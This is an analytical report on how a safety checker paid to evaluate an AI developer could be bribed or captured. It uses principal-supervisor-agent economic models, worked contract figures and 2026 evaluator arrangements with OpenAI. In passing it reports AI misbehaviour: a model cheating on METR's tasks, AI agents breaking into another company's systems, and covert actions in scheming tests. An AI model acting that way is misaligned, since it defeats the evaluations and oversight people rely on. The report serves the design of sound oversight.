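# Collusion and capture between an AI developer and the safety contractor that checks it

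## What would it mean to hire one contractor to build the AI and another to check it?

This report considers a public AI project in which a government, or a group of governments, pays one contractor to build highly capable AI systems and another to examine those systems and report whether they are safe. Collusion between an inspector and the firm it inspects is any understanding, usually unspoken, in which the inspector hides or softens its findings and the firm rewards it for doing so. Capture happens when an inspector comes to lean towards the firm's interests or outlook over time, whether or not the two have made a deal. Collusion is a standard subject in the economics of organisations, and economists have studied both problems in financial auditing, environmental inspection and public procurement.

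The government is the principal, the party that hires and pays. One contractor, the developer, builds the AI, and another, the checker, examines the developer's work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes the general form of this arrangement. A principal is at the top, an "agent" at the bottom does the productive work, and a "supervisor" in between is meant to find out what the principal cannot see. One of his examples is a government, its defence department and a defence contractor. Another is the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a doctoral student.

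The government pays the developer for systems and the checker for findings, and no money passes between the two contractors. Tirole calls payments of this kind overt rewards, because every party can see them and take them into account in its own contract. But the checker also needs the developer to provide access to unreleased models, training records, computing time, and engineers willing to answer questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in today's private market, a developer typically opens confidential information to outsiders under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and has a large say in when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result. A government that hires both contractors could write many of those terms itself, but it would find it much harder to supply the engineers' knowledge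 of their own system.

### Why split the work

The usual argument for two contracts comes from a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, in which workers have several tasks. If pay rises with performance on the task the employer can measure, a worker with limited time shifts effort from the other tasks to that one. In their well-known example, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on curiosity and clear expression, which the tests do not measure.

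A single AI contractor responsible for both capability and safety would face the same choice. A buyer can see capability in scores on coding and mathematics problems. Safety is largely the absence of rare failures, and the buyer cannot easily tell how hard anyone looked for them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of the existing evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has a commercial reason to criticise other people's tests, but his complaint fits the assumption the theory relies on.

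The model also gives a formula for the best bonus. Suppose the government can measure capability work but not safety work, and suppose the contractor is indifferent to risk. One more unit of capability work brings the government some value, v. It also leads the contractor to drop a certain amount of safety work, s, and each unit of that safety work was worth w. The bonus per unit of capability work should equal what the government gains on balance:

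bonus = v − (s × w)

With invented figures, let v be 10, w be 8 and s be 0.75. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4. A government that offered the full 10 would go on buying capability work past the point where it was worth the safety work lost. If safety work were worth 14 instead of 8, the formula would give a figure slightly below zero, and the government should offer no capability bonus at all. (A contractor that dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus still, since the bonus makes its income uncertain.)

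Separate contracts reduce s to zero for checking. The developer has no checking duties to neglect, so the government can reward it strongly for progress, while the checker has a contract with weak bonuses or none. Holmström and Milgrom likewise concluded that, in general, easily measured tasks should be grouped in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones.

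This argument is limited because checking is only one part of safety work. The developer still decides how to train a model and how long to spend on a strange result, and it can neglect these things for the sake of speed. The checker's report helps because it gives the government a measure, however rough, to which it can tie the developer's fee. A simpler alternative is to keep one contractor and pay it a flat fee, which also removes the temptation but weakens the incentive to build. A government that believes it is in a race will probably not choose this. A single contractor does have one advantage, since the people who built a system often know best where it is likely to fail. Brundage and colleagues still favour outside checkers, citing the poor record in other industries of companies that verify their own claims.

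In exchange, the government gives up certainty about where its information comes from. It relies on a report by a party that the developer can influence, and the more money depends on the report, the more the developer gains by influencing it. As Tirole points out, a supervisor's greater expertise lets it cover for the agent, for instance by overstating the quality of the work. A flat fee would be enough to keep the checker honest if the government could see every favour that passed between the two contractors, but it is not enough when they can hide rewards.

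### Collusion, capture, error and lack of skill

A checker's report can be wrong for reasons unrelated to collusion, and those reasons are easily confused with it. For example, a checker that has not colluded with the developer might still tell the government that a new coding model does not insert hidden flaws into the software it writes, when the model does.

In a case of collusion, the checker's staff saw the AI's flaws in a few per cent of their trials. Before the report was due, a manager at the developer mentioned that the company would need an evaluator for its next two commercial models. Neither side promised anything, but the prospect of that work was enough for the checker to move the finding to an appendix and describe it as a quirk of the test.

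A captured checker might see the same flaws and file them as minor in good faith, even though the developer has offered its staff nothing. They have worked beside the developer's engineers for two years, using the same tools and vocabulary, and have come to share the view that such problems disappear with the next round of training.

A checker can miss a flaw through honest error, without any sympathy for the developer. If the model inserts a flaw in one of every 2,000 pieces of code on average, a competent team that examines 500 independent samples will see no flaw nearly four times in five. That team could improve its chances by examining more samples. More trials would not help an unskilled checker that ran only a standard coding benchmark, because such a benchmark tests whether a program works, and a program with a concealed flaw can still work.

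The developer can also deceive a willing and able checker, for example by withholding logs or submitting a different version of the model, which makes the checker one of the victims. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale by how much the auditor has to take the company's word, and only at the top step could an auditor rule out deception serious enough to matter. They put the best current practice at the lowest step and judge the two highest not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A checker in 2026 may therefore pass on a false assurance simply because it had to take the developer's word.

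All of these reports look alike to the government. A pattern of mistakes that always favour the developer does not prove much, because an unskilled checker's mistakes will mostly favour the developer too. A poor test that finds nothing gives the same result as a good test of a safe system. The checker's working records are a better guide. In a case of collusion, somebody at the checker knew more than the report disclosed, and notes or raw results may show the gap. Honest error and lack of skill leave no such gap. Capture is harder to detect, because the records and the report can agree on the facts and err only in not taking them seriously enough.

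Collusion and capture call for different remedies. A colluding checker has weighed what it gains by staying silent, so a large enough reward for reporting flaws, or penalty for hiding them, can change its decision. A captured checker believes it is already reporting honestly, so the same reward may do very little, and bringing in new people might do more. Neither remedy fixes a checker that does not know how to test for hidden flaws.

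Real cases are not always easy to classify as collusion or capture. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen sided with their employees most of the time. Crozier also described many situations in which common sense, and even the general interest, led a controller to falsify information so that the group he monitored could achieve adequate results. Tirole offers this as evidence that coalitions form inside hierarchies, but concedes that part of his case rests on "casual empiricism". The foremen's behaviour fits capture at least as well, since nothing in Tirole's summary shows that the workers gave them money or anything else in return for their loyalty.

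### How close existing programmes come

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a public AI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to build a national platform for speeding up scientific research with AI. Private AI companies take part mainly as donors and research partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed the first group of collaborators, and insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which are normally statements of intent, not purchases. Anthropic was among the signatories.

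Larger commitments followed in October 2026, when eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The chip maker Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $150 million each for Anthropic and Google. The government also funded 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One funding round, worth $293 million, required large teams to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that companies took part in more of the initial 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did.

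So the department pays for research projects that use AI, while the AI companies contribute models and computing they developed for their own business. A good part of the value goes from the developers to the government, the reverse of the arrangement described above. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the industry contribution at $2.5 billion by November 2026, alongside more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies. It quotes the mission's director, Darío Gil, as saying "We are limited by funding". The government therefore has reason to keep these companies happy, and any safety contractor it hired to examine their models would be aware of that.

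Genesis includes some safety work. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of guidance for researchers on AI safety and on evaluating AI agents, written by a team co-led by scientists from two Department of Energy national laboratories. Use of the guidance is voluntary, and no independent party reports on whether researchers follow it. An outside organisation, TechWerx, administers the consortium through which companies take part, but the department describes only working groups, member meetings and technology showcases, not inspections. None of these accounts mentions a separately paid safety contractor, though a laboratory may still have hired one.

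The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes closer on the checking side. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models for testing before and after their release. The government, as the principal, does the checking with its own staff. The companies take part voluntarily and build the models for their own customers. The agreements as announced involved no government contract to build a frontier model and no second contractor to check one.

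Trump's announcement of 4 October 2026, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), gives the Super Intelligence Force the task of coordinating federal efforts and the government's dealings with AI companies and others. The Force neither builds nor tests AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not function as a research laboratory. It has until early February 2027, 120 days from the announcement, to report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force and has called for "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports from developers, who would then be reporting on themselves.

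The voluntary accord that leading AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 includes outside checkers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. The developer will thus hire the party that examines it, and the government will not employ the auditor or, on the published terms, receive its findings. Some evaluators avoid this financial dependence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs. It still needs their cooperation to see anything confidential.

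On the public evidence, none of these programmes pays one contractor to build frontier AI and another to check it, so claims about how such a pair would behave are inferences from economic theory and from industries where checkers have a longer record. Some of those inferences will be safer than others. An emissions inspector reads an instrument, and a second inspector can read it again the next day. An AI checker who has to decide whether a strange result is a warning or a quirk of the test can much more easily be wrong, or be persuaded to change their conclusion.

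## Why might a separately paid checker hide what it finds?

A checker paid by the government gains nothing from a false report unless somebody rewards it for one. The developer may be willing to do so, because a bad finding can cost it a large fee. Tirole's model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent can be used to work out when a reward would keep the checker silent, and how much the government would have to pay to prevent that.

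In the model, the government first sets out how it will pay each contractor, and both accept. The developer then decides how much care to take, which the government cannot see. All three observe an outcome, which may be only that the system was delivered. The checker also observes something the government does not, such as the number of faults in a sample, and reports to the government. The government then pays both contractors according to the outcome and the report.

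The checker can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Tirole gives the example of a production engineer who tests a sample of a worker's pieces. If he finds five faulty ones, he can show the principal only two, but he cannot claim to have found six, because the worker would challenge him to produce the sixth. Economists call this kind of evidence "hard". An AI equivalent would be a prompt that reliably makes a coding model insert a security flaw, since the government's own staff could run the prompt and see the result.

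The last element is the side payment, which is anything of value that the developer gives the checker outside the official contracts. It is rarely cash, and the government either cannot see it or cannot prove what it was for.

### Why a flat fee stops working

When side payments are impossible, a checker paid a flat fee has no reason to lie, because it receives the same amount whatever it reports. A flat fee is also the cheapest arrangement if the checker dislikes risk, because it will accept lower average pay for a guaranteed income. The government can then write the developer's contract as if it had seen the evidence itself, and reduce the developer's fee when the checker reports faults.

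If a finding would cost the developer $100 million, the developer has a reason to buy the checker's silence. A checker on a flat fee loses nothing by hiding the finding, so even a favour worth $1 million would leave it better off.

Paying the checker separately does not solve this problem. Tirole compares a principal who pays both the supervisor and the agent directly with one who pays only the supervisor and leaves the supervisor to pay the agent. The two arrangements give the same result once hidden transfers are possible, because the supervisor and the agent can move money between themselves, so only their combined income matters. He adds that paying both directly may still make hidden transfers easier to stop in practice.

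The order in which contracts are signed also matters. The government can take every payment into account if everyone signs at the same time and in full view, but if the contractors can make their own deal afterwards, they will design it around terms the government can no longer change.

### Two extreme cases

How much damage hidden payments do depends on what else the government can see. In one of Tirole's examples, the principal (here, the government) can see only that the goods have arrived. The checker's information would cost the government just an ordinary wage if there were no hidden payments, but hidden payments make the checker worthless. The two contractors can be treated as one business with a shared income. If the government pays the pair less when the checker reports faults, they hide the faults. If it pays them more, they report the faults and benefit from having them. Either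 way, a worse system never lowers their joint income, so a developer that shares in that income has no reason to take care. The government does best to pay a fixed amount and do without the checker.

Tirole describes this example as extreme. If the principal can observe something related to quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to press the agent. For an AI system, the government might tie pay to the number of serious incidents in the first years of use, although the worst failures may be too rare or come too late to affect anyone's pay.

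In the opposite case, hidden payments cause no loss, provided that the government can measure the outcome in money and the checker is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as much as a certain $1 million. The government can then pass the whole outcome to the checker, good or bad, and keep a fixed sum for itself. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, compares this to selling the firm to the supervisor. The checker now bears the cost of every fault it overlooks, so it has no reason to take a bribe smaller than that cost.

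No ordinary safety contractor could take on this role for advanced AI. If a system caused $50 billion of damage, a firm with assets of $100 million would go bankrupt after paying 0.2 per cent of the loss.

### The price of an honest report

Tirole's 1986 article deals with a case between these extremes. As Mookherjee restates it, the agent knows whether its job is easy or hard, but the principal sees only how much the agent produces. An agent with an easy job could slack off and pretend the job was hard, so the principal has to offer a bonus for high output. A supervisor who can prove that the job was easy saves the principal this bonus. The agent would lose the bonus if the supervisor reported this, so it is willing to share the money with the supervisor in exchange for silence.

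A safety finding has the same structure, since it is a piece of proof that costs the developer money. The amount the developer loses when the checker reports is the collusion stake, D. A side payment usually loses some of its value on the way, because it takes the form of favours and carries a risk of exposure. Let k, the transfer efficiency, be what one dollar of side payment is worth to the checker. (Tirole's model has no such loss, so k is 1.) The most the developer could offer is then worth k × D to the checker, and the checker will report only if

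pay with a reported finding − pay without one ≥ k × D

This is the coalition constraint. When k is 1, it requires the two contractors together to earn at least as much when the checker reports as when it stays silent. A contract that satisfies the constraint is collusion-proof.

According to Tirole's result, now called the collusion-proofness principle, the government loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, so tolerating some collusion would not save it money. Suppose k is 0.4, and a report would cost the developer $100 million and earn the checker nothing extra. The developer spends $50 million on favours, which the checker values at $20 million, and the checker hides the finding. The government could instead have written a contract under which a report costs the developer $50 million and earns the checker $20 million. Both contractors would be exactly as well off as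 under the secret deal. The government, however, would learn about the fault and save $30 million, because it would keep $50 million of the developer's fee and pay the checker only $20 million.

An example with invented figures shows what a collusion-proof contract costs. Suppose that one new system in five is unsafe, and that a competent check produces proof in half of those cases. The checker then has a finding to report in one review out of ten (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If D is $100 million and k is 0.4, the developer would spend up to $100 million to keep a finding quiet, and that payment would be worth $40 million to the checker. The government must therefore pay at least $40 million more for a report with proof than for one without it. Because one review in ten produces proof, the reward costs an average of $4 million per review.

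For this money, the government gets a report it can learn from. If an honest checker finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. A clean report from a checker that hides everything it finds leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

### Who bears the cost

The government may be able to recover the $4 million. Suppose the checker needs to average $10 million per review to cover its costs and earn a normal return. The government can offer a base fee of $6 million, plus $40 million for a finding. The checker then receives $6 million for nine reviews out of ten and $46 million for the other, which averages $10 million, so the government pays nothing extra for honest reporting. Tirole argues more generally that being able to collude does not make the two parties richer, because a rational principal expects them to try and sets their pay so that each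 earns only what it could earn elsewhere.

This works only if the checker can tolerate the risk. Its chance of going ten reviews in a row without a finding is about 35 per cent, and it would then have earned $60 million against the $100 million it needed. A checker that dislikes such risks will want higher average pay to compensate. In Mookherjee's account, collusion is expensive because of this premium, which grows with the supervisor's aversion to risk. If the supervisor cannot bear any risk, the principal has to give up the agent's bonus. Even then, a supervisor with no better job available is worth hiring, because it will still pass on any proof that favours the agent. That is less helpful with AI, because proof that a system is safe is much harder to get than proof that it is not.

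Limited liability can also keep the government from recovering the whole $4 million. It means that a contractor's pay cannot fall below some floor, because the contractor has no money to hand back or because the law protects it. With a floor of zero, the government can recover the full amount only if the checker needs at least $4 million per review. If the checker needs only $3 million, the base fee would have to be minus $1 million, and the checker would owe the government money nine times out of ten. In practice the floor is probably higher than zero, since a small checker has to pay for staff and computing as it goes. If those bills come to $8 million per review and the firm has no reserves, the base fee cannot go below $8 million. The average cost is then $12 million, which is $2 million more than the checker needed.

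The government can also offer a smaller reward if it reduces what the developer stands to lose. If D were $50 million, a reward of $20 million would be enough, at an average cost of $2 million per review. Mookherjee notes that the principal in Tirole's model both rewards disclosure and weakens the agent's incentives. However, reducing the developer's potential loss also gives it less reason to prevent faults.

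The cost of preventing collusion also depends on what the checker examines. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000) shows that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and the evidence is hard. The likely reason is that an agent with a good contract does the work, so there is no shirking to report and the principal rarely has to pay the reward. By contrast, the government in the example above pays the $40 million even when everyone behaves well, because a careful developer can still build an unsafe system. *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (Açıkgöz 2018) likewise finds that monitoring effort is cheaper than monitoring output when both are equally easy to prove. These findings support having the checker verify that the developer did the agreed safety work. The system still needs to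 be tested, though, because no one yet knows what safety work would be sufficient.

### Paying the checker not to look

In all of these cases the checker has already found something, but the developer can also approach it earlier and reward it for not searching. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's 1986 model, along with a cost of supervision. It calls rewarding the checker for not searching *ex ante* collusion, and suppressing a finding *ex post* collusion. The sociologist Melville Dalton described a similar practice in factories, where safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they would not see anything they would feel obliged to report.

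Tirole assumes the checker's search is free. Suppose instead that a proper search costs the checker $3 million of its $10 million, and that the government cannot tell whether the checker has done one. A flat fee then fails even without a bribe, because the checker can do a token search and keep the $3 million.

The $40 million reward improves matters only a little. Searching earns the checker an average of $4 million and costs it $3 million, which leaves a gain of $1 million. The developer can match that gain with favours that cost it $2.5 million. In return it escapes a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, which is an average loss of $10 million, so the deal is clearly worth making. To prevent it, the government has to pay the checker enough to cover the search as well as the most the developer could offer:

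reward for a finding ≥ k × D + (cost of searching ÷ chance of a finding)

With these figures, the reward has to be 40 + (3 ÷ 0.1) = $70 million. The developer may also save money on its own safety work once it knows nobody will check it. If it saves $5 million, it can offer the checker another $2 million of value in each review, and the reward has to rise to $90 million.

| What the contract prevents | Reward for a finding | Average reward per review | Base fee if the checker can bear the risk | Average cost if the base fee cannot go below $8M |
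|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a finding | $40M | $4M | $6M | $12M |
| Also, payment for not searching | $70M | $7M | $3M | $15M |
| The same, when the developer also saves $5M of safety work | $90M | $9M | $1M | $17M |

The remedy in Bac and Kucuksenel is similar, with the principal widening the gap between what the supervisor earns for an empty report and what it earns for a report with evidence. They also find that the principal can ignore *ex ante* collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information, because the added term in the formula is then small. If searching cost $200,000 instead of $3 million, the required reward would be $42 million. If the search still cost $3 million but only one review in a hundred produced a finding, it would have to be $340 million. Testing an advanced AI system for rare and serious faults is probably closer to the expensive case.

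The two forms of collusion may need separate treatment. In a working paper, Bac and Küçükşenel (2005) report that the principal can ignore one or the other, depending on the circumstances. Açıkgöz finds that preventing one does not necessarily prevent the other. In his model, the supervisor can find proof of good or bad results, and the principal can pay for either. A generous payment for proof of good results gives the supervisor a reason to look, but no reason to reveal proof of bad ones.

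Açıkgöz's formulas also show what the additional protection costs when nobody's pay can fall below zero. Suppose careful work costs the agent 1 unit and succeeds half the time, and a check costs the supervisor 1 unit and produces proof half the time. The cheapest contract that prevents only the hiding of findings costs the principal 4 units on average. A contract that also stops the agent from paying the supervisor not to look costs 6. For some other values, he reports, the cost doubles.

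Several features of AI testing would suit this kind of deal, though this is inferred from how the testing works and has not been measured. An honest checker in the example misses half of all unsafe systems, so a missed fault looks like bad luck. If the government relied on the reports alone, it would need to see 29 clean reviews in a row before the chance of an honest checker producing such a run fell below 5 per cent. Few governments will commission that many reviews of frontier systems from one contractor. Later accidents would not provide strong evidence much sooner. An honest checker has about a 3 per cent chance of missing five unsafe systems in a row, but if one system in five is unsafe, it takes about 25 reviews to come across five.

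A checker that never searched would also leave less to discover in its records. Its files would contain no hidden finding, only a small set of tests that it could blame on a tight deadline. The developer might just suggest a narrower scope or a shorter testing period. The favours can also be smaller. In the example, $2.5 million in each review is enough to prevent the search, but a checker that has already found a fault and expects a $40 million reward will not stay silent for less than $100 million of favours.

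### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI

The weakest assumption seems to be that the government knows the relevant numbers. Nobody knows reliably how often new frontier systems are unsafe in ways that matter, or how often a good check would prove it. The value of favours is just as hard to estimate. If k were really 0.7, a checker would have to be paid $70 million to turn down the developer's best offer, and a contract that paid $40 million would fail without anyone noticing.

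Assuming hard evidence is reasonable for some AI findings, such as a prompt that reliably triggers a hidden flaw, but not for the checker's judgement that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The government cannot confirm such a judgement by rerunning a script, and a $40 million reward would also tempt the checker to raise false alarms.

Tirole assumes that supervisors compete for the job, which lets the principal push the base fee down. Only a few organisations can test frontier AI in depth, so a checker could probably refuse a base fee of $6 million. He also assumes that the parties collude only after they have accepted the principal's terms. Mookherjee et al. (2020), who study collusion over whether to take part at all, point out that experts often have prior connections with the people they assess, as credit rating agencies do with borrowers. A checker that had worked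 for the developer before could agree with it in advance to hold out for softer terms.

A checker may also have its own reasons to stay silent. In his conclusion, Tirole considers a supervisor that commits itself to a level of supervision before the agent starts work. Reporting a mistake then means admitting that the supervision was inadequate, so the supervisor is more inclined to cover it up. His example is a colonel answering for his regiment. An AI checker that approved one version of a model would be in a similar position if it found a fault in the next version that was already present in the approved one.

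Side deals are not legally enforceable, so the parties need some other reason to keep their word. Açıkgöz says that he, like others who study one-off dealings, assumes enforcement without explaining it. Tirole's explanation is that the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and that the agent can see better than the principal whether the supervisor has kept its side of the bargain. This seems plausible for AI, where the same few developers and evaluators deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that has run similar tests itself, or hosts the checker's tests on its own machines, also knows roughly what an honest report would contain.

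Other assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. It treats each contractor as one person, whereas a real deal might need the silence of ten employees. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the deal, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would. The supervisor in Tirole's model also cares only about income, but some people who test AI for a living do so because they worry about what it might do.

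Honest checkers complicate the collusion-proofness principle, however. According to Açıkgöz's summary, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée showed in 1996 that if the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, a reward large enough to stop the dishonest ones also goes to the honest ones, who would have reported anyway. Allowing some collusion can then be cheaper. In a factory this leads to some poor output, but in a public AI project it would leave an unknown number of unsafe systems with clean reports. The government would therefore need good evidence that its checkers were honest before it tried to save money this way.

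## How can a developer reward a checker without paying it?

Cash is the side payment a government could most easily trace, so a developer that wanted a lenient report would probably offer something else. The access and computing time that a checker needs anyway suit this purpose, because the developer supplies them openly and the government usually cannot see whether the next favour depends on the last report. Nobody seems to have measured k, the value to the checker of each dollar the developer spends on such favours, so its size has to be inferred from how each favour works.

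### Access and the next invitation

Deeper access is probably the favour an AI checker wants most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model shortly before release come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer uses the model internally. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees. An evaluator can want this access for public-spirited reasons and still be reluctant to annoy the company that grants it.

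A developer can give a checker more access after a friendly review and less after a hostile one, and it can nearly always cite security as the reason. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes the terms of Transluce's own review. Its staff may ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can see the refusals, but it is much harder for them to notice when a checker never asked.

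The worked example set k at 0.4, but access can be worth more to the checker than it costs the developer. Suppose a month of early access costs the developer $200,000 in staff time and security, and lets the checker do research it values at $1 million. Then k is 5. The risk of leaked secrets adds to the developer's cost and so lowers k. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. This risk also gives an honest developer a good reason to restrict access.

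However, a checker can use only a limited amount of access. Suppose access is worth at most $5 million to it in one review. That is too little to make it hide a finding for which the government pays $40 million. But with the same $40 million reward, a proper search leaves the checker only $1 million better off on average, so a developer could persuade it to search less by offering $5 million worth of access.

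An invitation to the next review works much the same way. Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses much of its possible work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A developer that needs an evaluator anyway gives up almost nothing by inviting a friendly one, so k is high. The public can see an invitation once the developer announces it, but can't see a decision not to invite someone.

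METR's experience counts against the idea that OpenAI simply drops its critics. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported detecting cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software set-up. METR staff still worked inside OpenAI twice that summer, and OpenAI chose METR again in November. But this is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and dropping a well-known critic soon afterwards would have looked bad.

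The November agreements also leave larger engagements undecided. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader review in early 2027, after the first, but have not settled the details. A second METR assessment depends on agreement about its scope, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Both evaluators will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it is still deciding how much more access to give them.

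### Compute, consulting, shares and credit

Testing large models takes a lot of expensive computing time. OpenAI covers this cost for Transluce, which otherwise takes no payment, and also provides devices and a workspace. Computing time is an ordinary expense of the review if the checker can use it only for the agreed tests, but it becomes a favour if the checker can also use it for its own research. A dollar of credit is then worth almost a dollar to a checker that would otherwise have bought the computing time, and it may cost a developer with idle machines less than a dollar. Usage records make this one of the easier favours to trace.

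Consulting leaves invoices, but they do not show whether the price was fair. Suppose the developer pays $2 million for advice that costs the checker $1.2 million to provide, so the checker gains $0.8 million. If the advice is useless, that gain costs the developer $2 million, and k is 0.4. If the advice is worth $1.5 million to the developer, the gain costs it only $0.5 million, and k is 1.6. Useful consulting is therefore a cheaper way to reward a checker than sham consulting, and it also looks more respectable.

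In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. He objects that AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers only simultaneous employment. He does not show that the earlier work softened the later report.

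Goodfire analyses the inner workings of AI models, and its work for OpenAI is hard to classify as checking or consulting. Its researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training and helping to fix unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi comments that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it also gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI as a client.

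A developer can also buy shares in the checker. If it pays $10 million for shares worth $6 million afterwards, it has given the other owners $4 million, and k is close to 1. The purchase is usually public, but the gift isn't, because nobody knows exactly what a young company is worth. The purchase can also influence the checker's managers long afterwards, since they may hope the developer will invest more later.

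Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A round in April 2025. Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, so if the stake mattered at all, it would be more likely to make Goodfire harsh than lenient. Leniency would be the worry if Goodfire reviewed Anthropic. Bak-Coleman does not know whether Anthropic still holds the shares, and notes that the public announcements do not state whether it has any control over Goodfire.

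The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If so, its owners turned down far more money than they could plausibly earn from any lenient safety report.

The last favour is shared credit, which is public because papers name their contributors. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents joint work with Apollo, including a training method that reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. A result like this can help a small research organisation attract staff and donors. The developer gives up little by sharing the credit, so k may be high, though only for a checker that cares about its standing among researchers.

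Joint work can also leave the checker with its own contributions to defend. Apollo will now assess whether training at OpenAI gives models a reason to undermine oversight. If that training uses methods Apollo helped to develop or test, a bad finding would reflect on Apollo's earlier work.

### Influence without a deal

Capture can begin with helpful answers. When a checker's staff find something odd, the developer's engineers are often the only people who can explain it, and most of their explanations will be right. After many correct explanations, the staff will be quicker to accept the next one.

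METR had to rely on OpenAI in this way in June. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It therefore relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed misbehaviour by the model. This reasoning is sensible, and METR set it out openly, but part of it depends on what OpenAI chose to share.

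Controlling whom the checker talks to can have a similar effect. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

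Suppose that 3 of the 60 engineers who worked on a model have serious doubts about it. A checker that interviews 6 of the 60 at random has about a 28 per cent chance of meeting at least one doubter, and interviewing 12 would raise that to about 49 per cent. If the developer picks the engineers, the chance can fall to zero even without bad intent, because managers tend to suggest people who know the system well and are proud of it.

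The developer can also influence what the checker regards as a good test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and aims to inform emerging standards. Its advice may be sound, since OpenAI has worked with many evaluators, but a checker that learns its methods from the developer is less likely to notice what those methods miss.

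### What OpenAI's evaluators agreed to in 2026

METR carried out its June evaluation under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it. METR said in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and would not judge its safety conclusions. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review.

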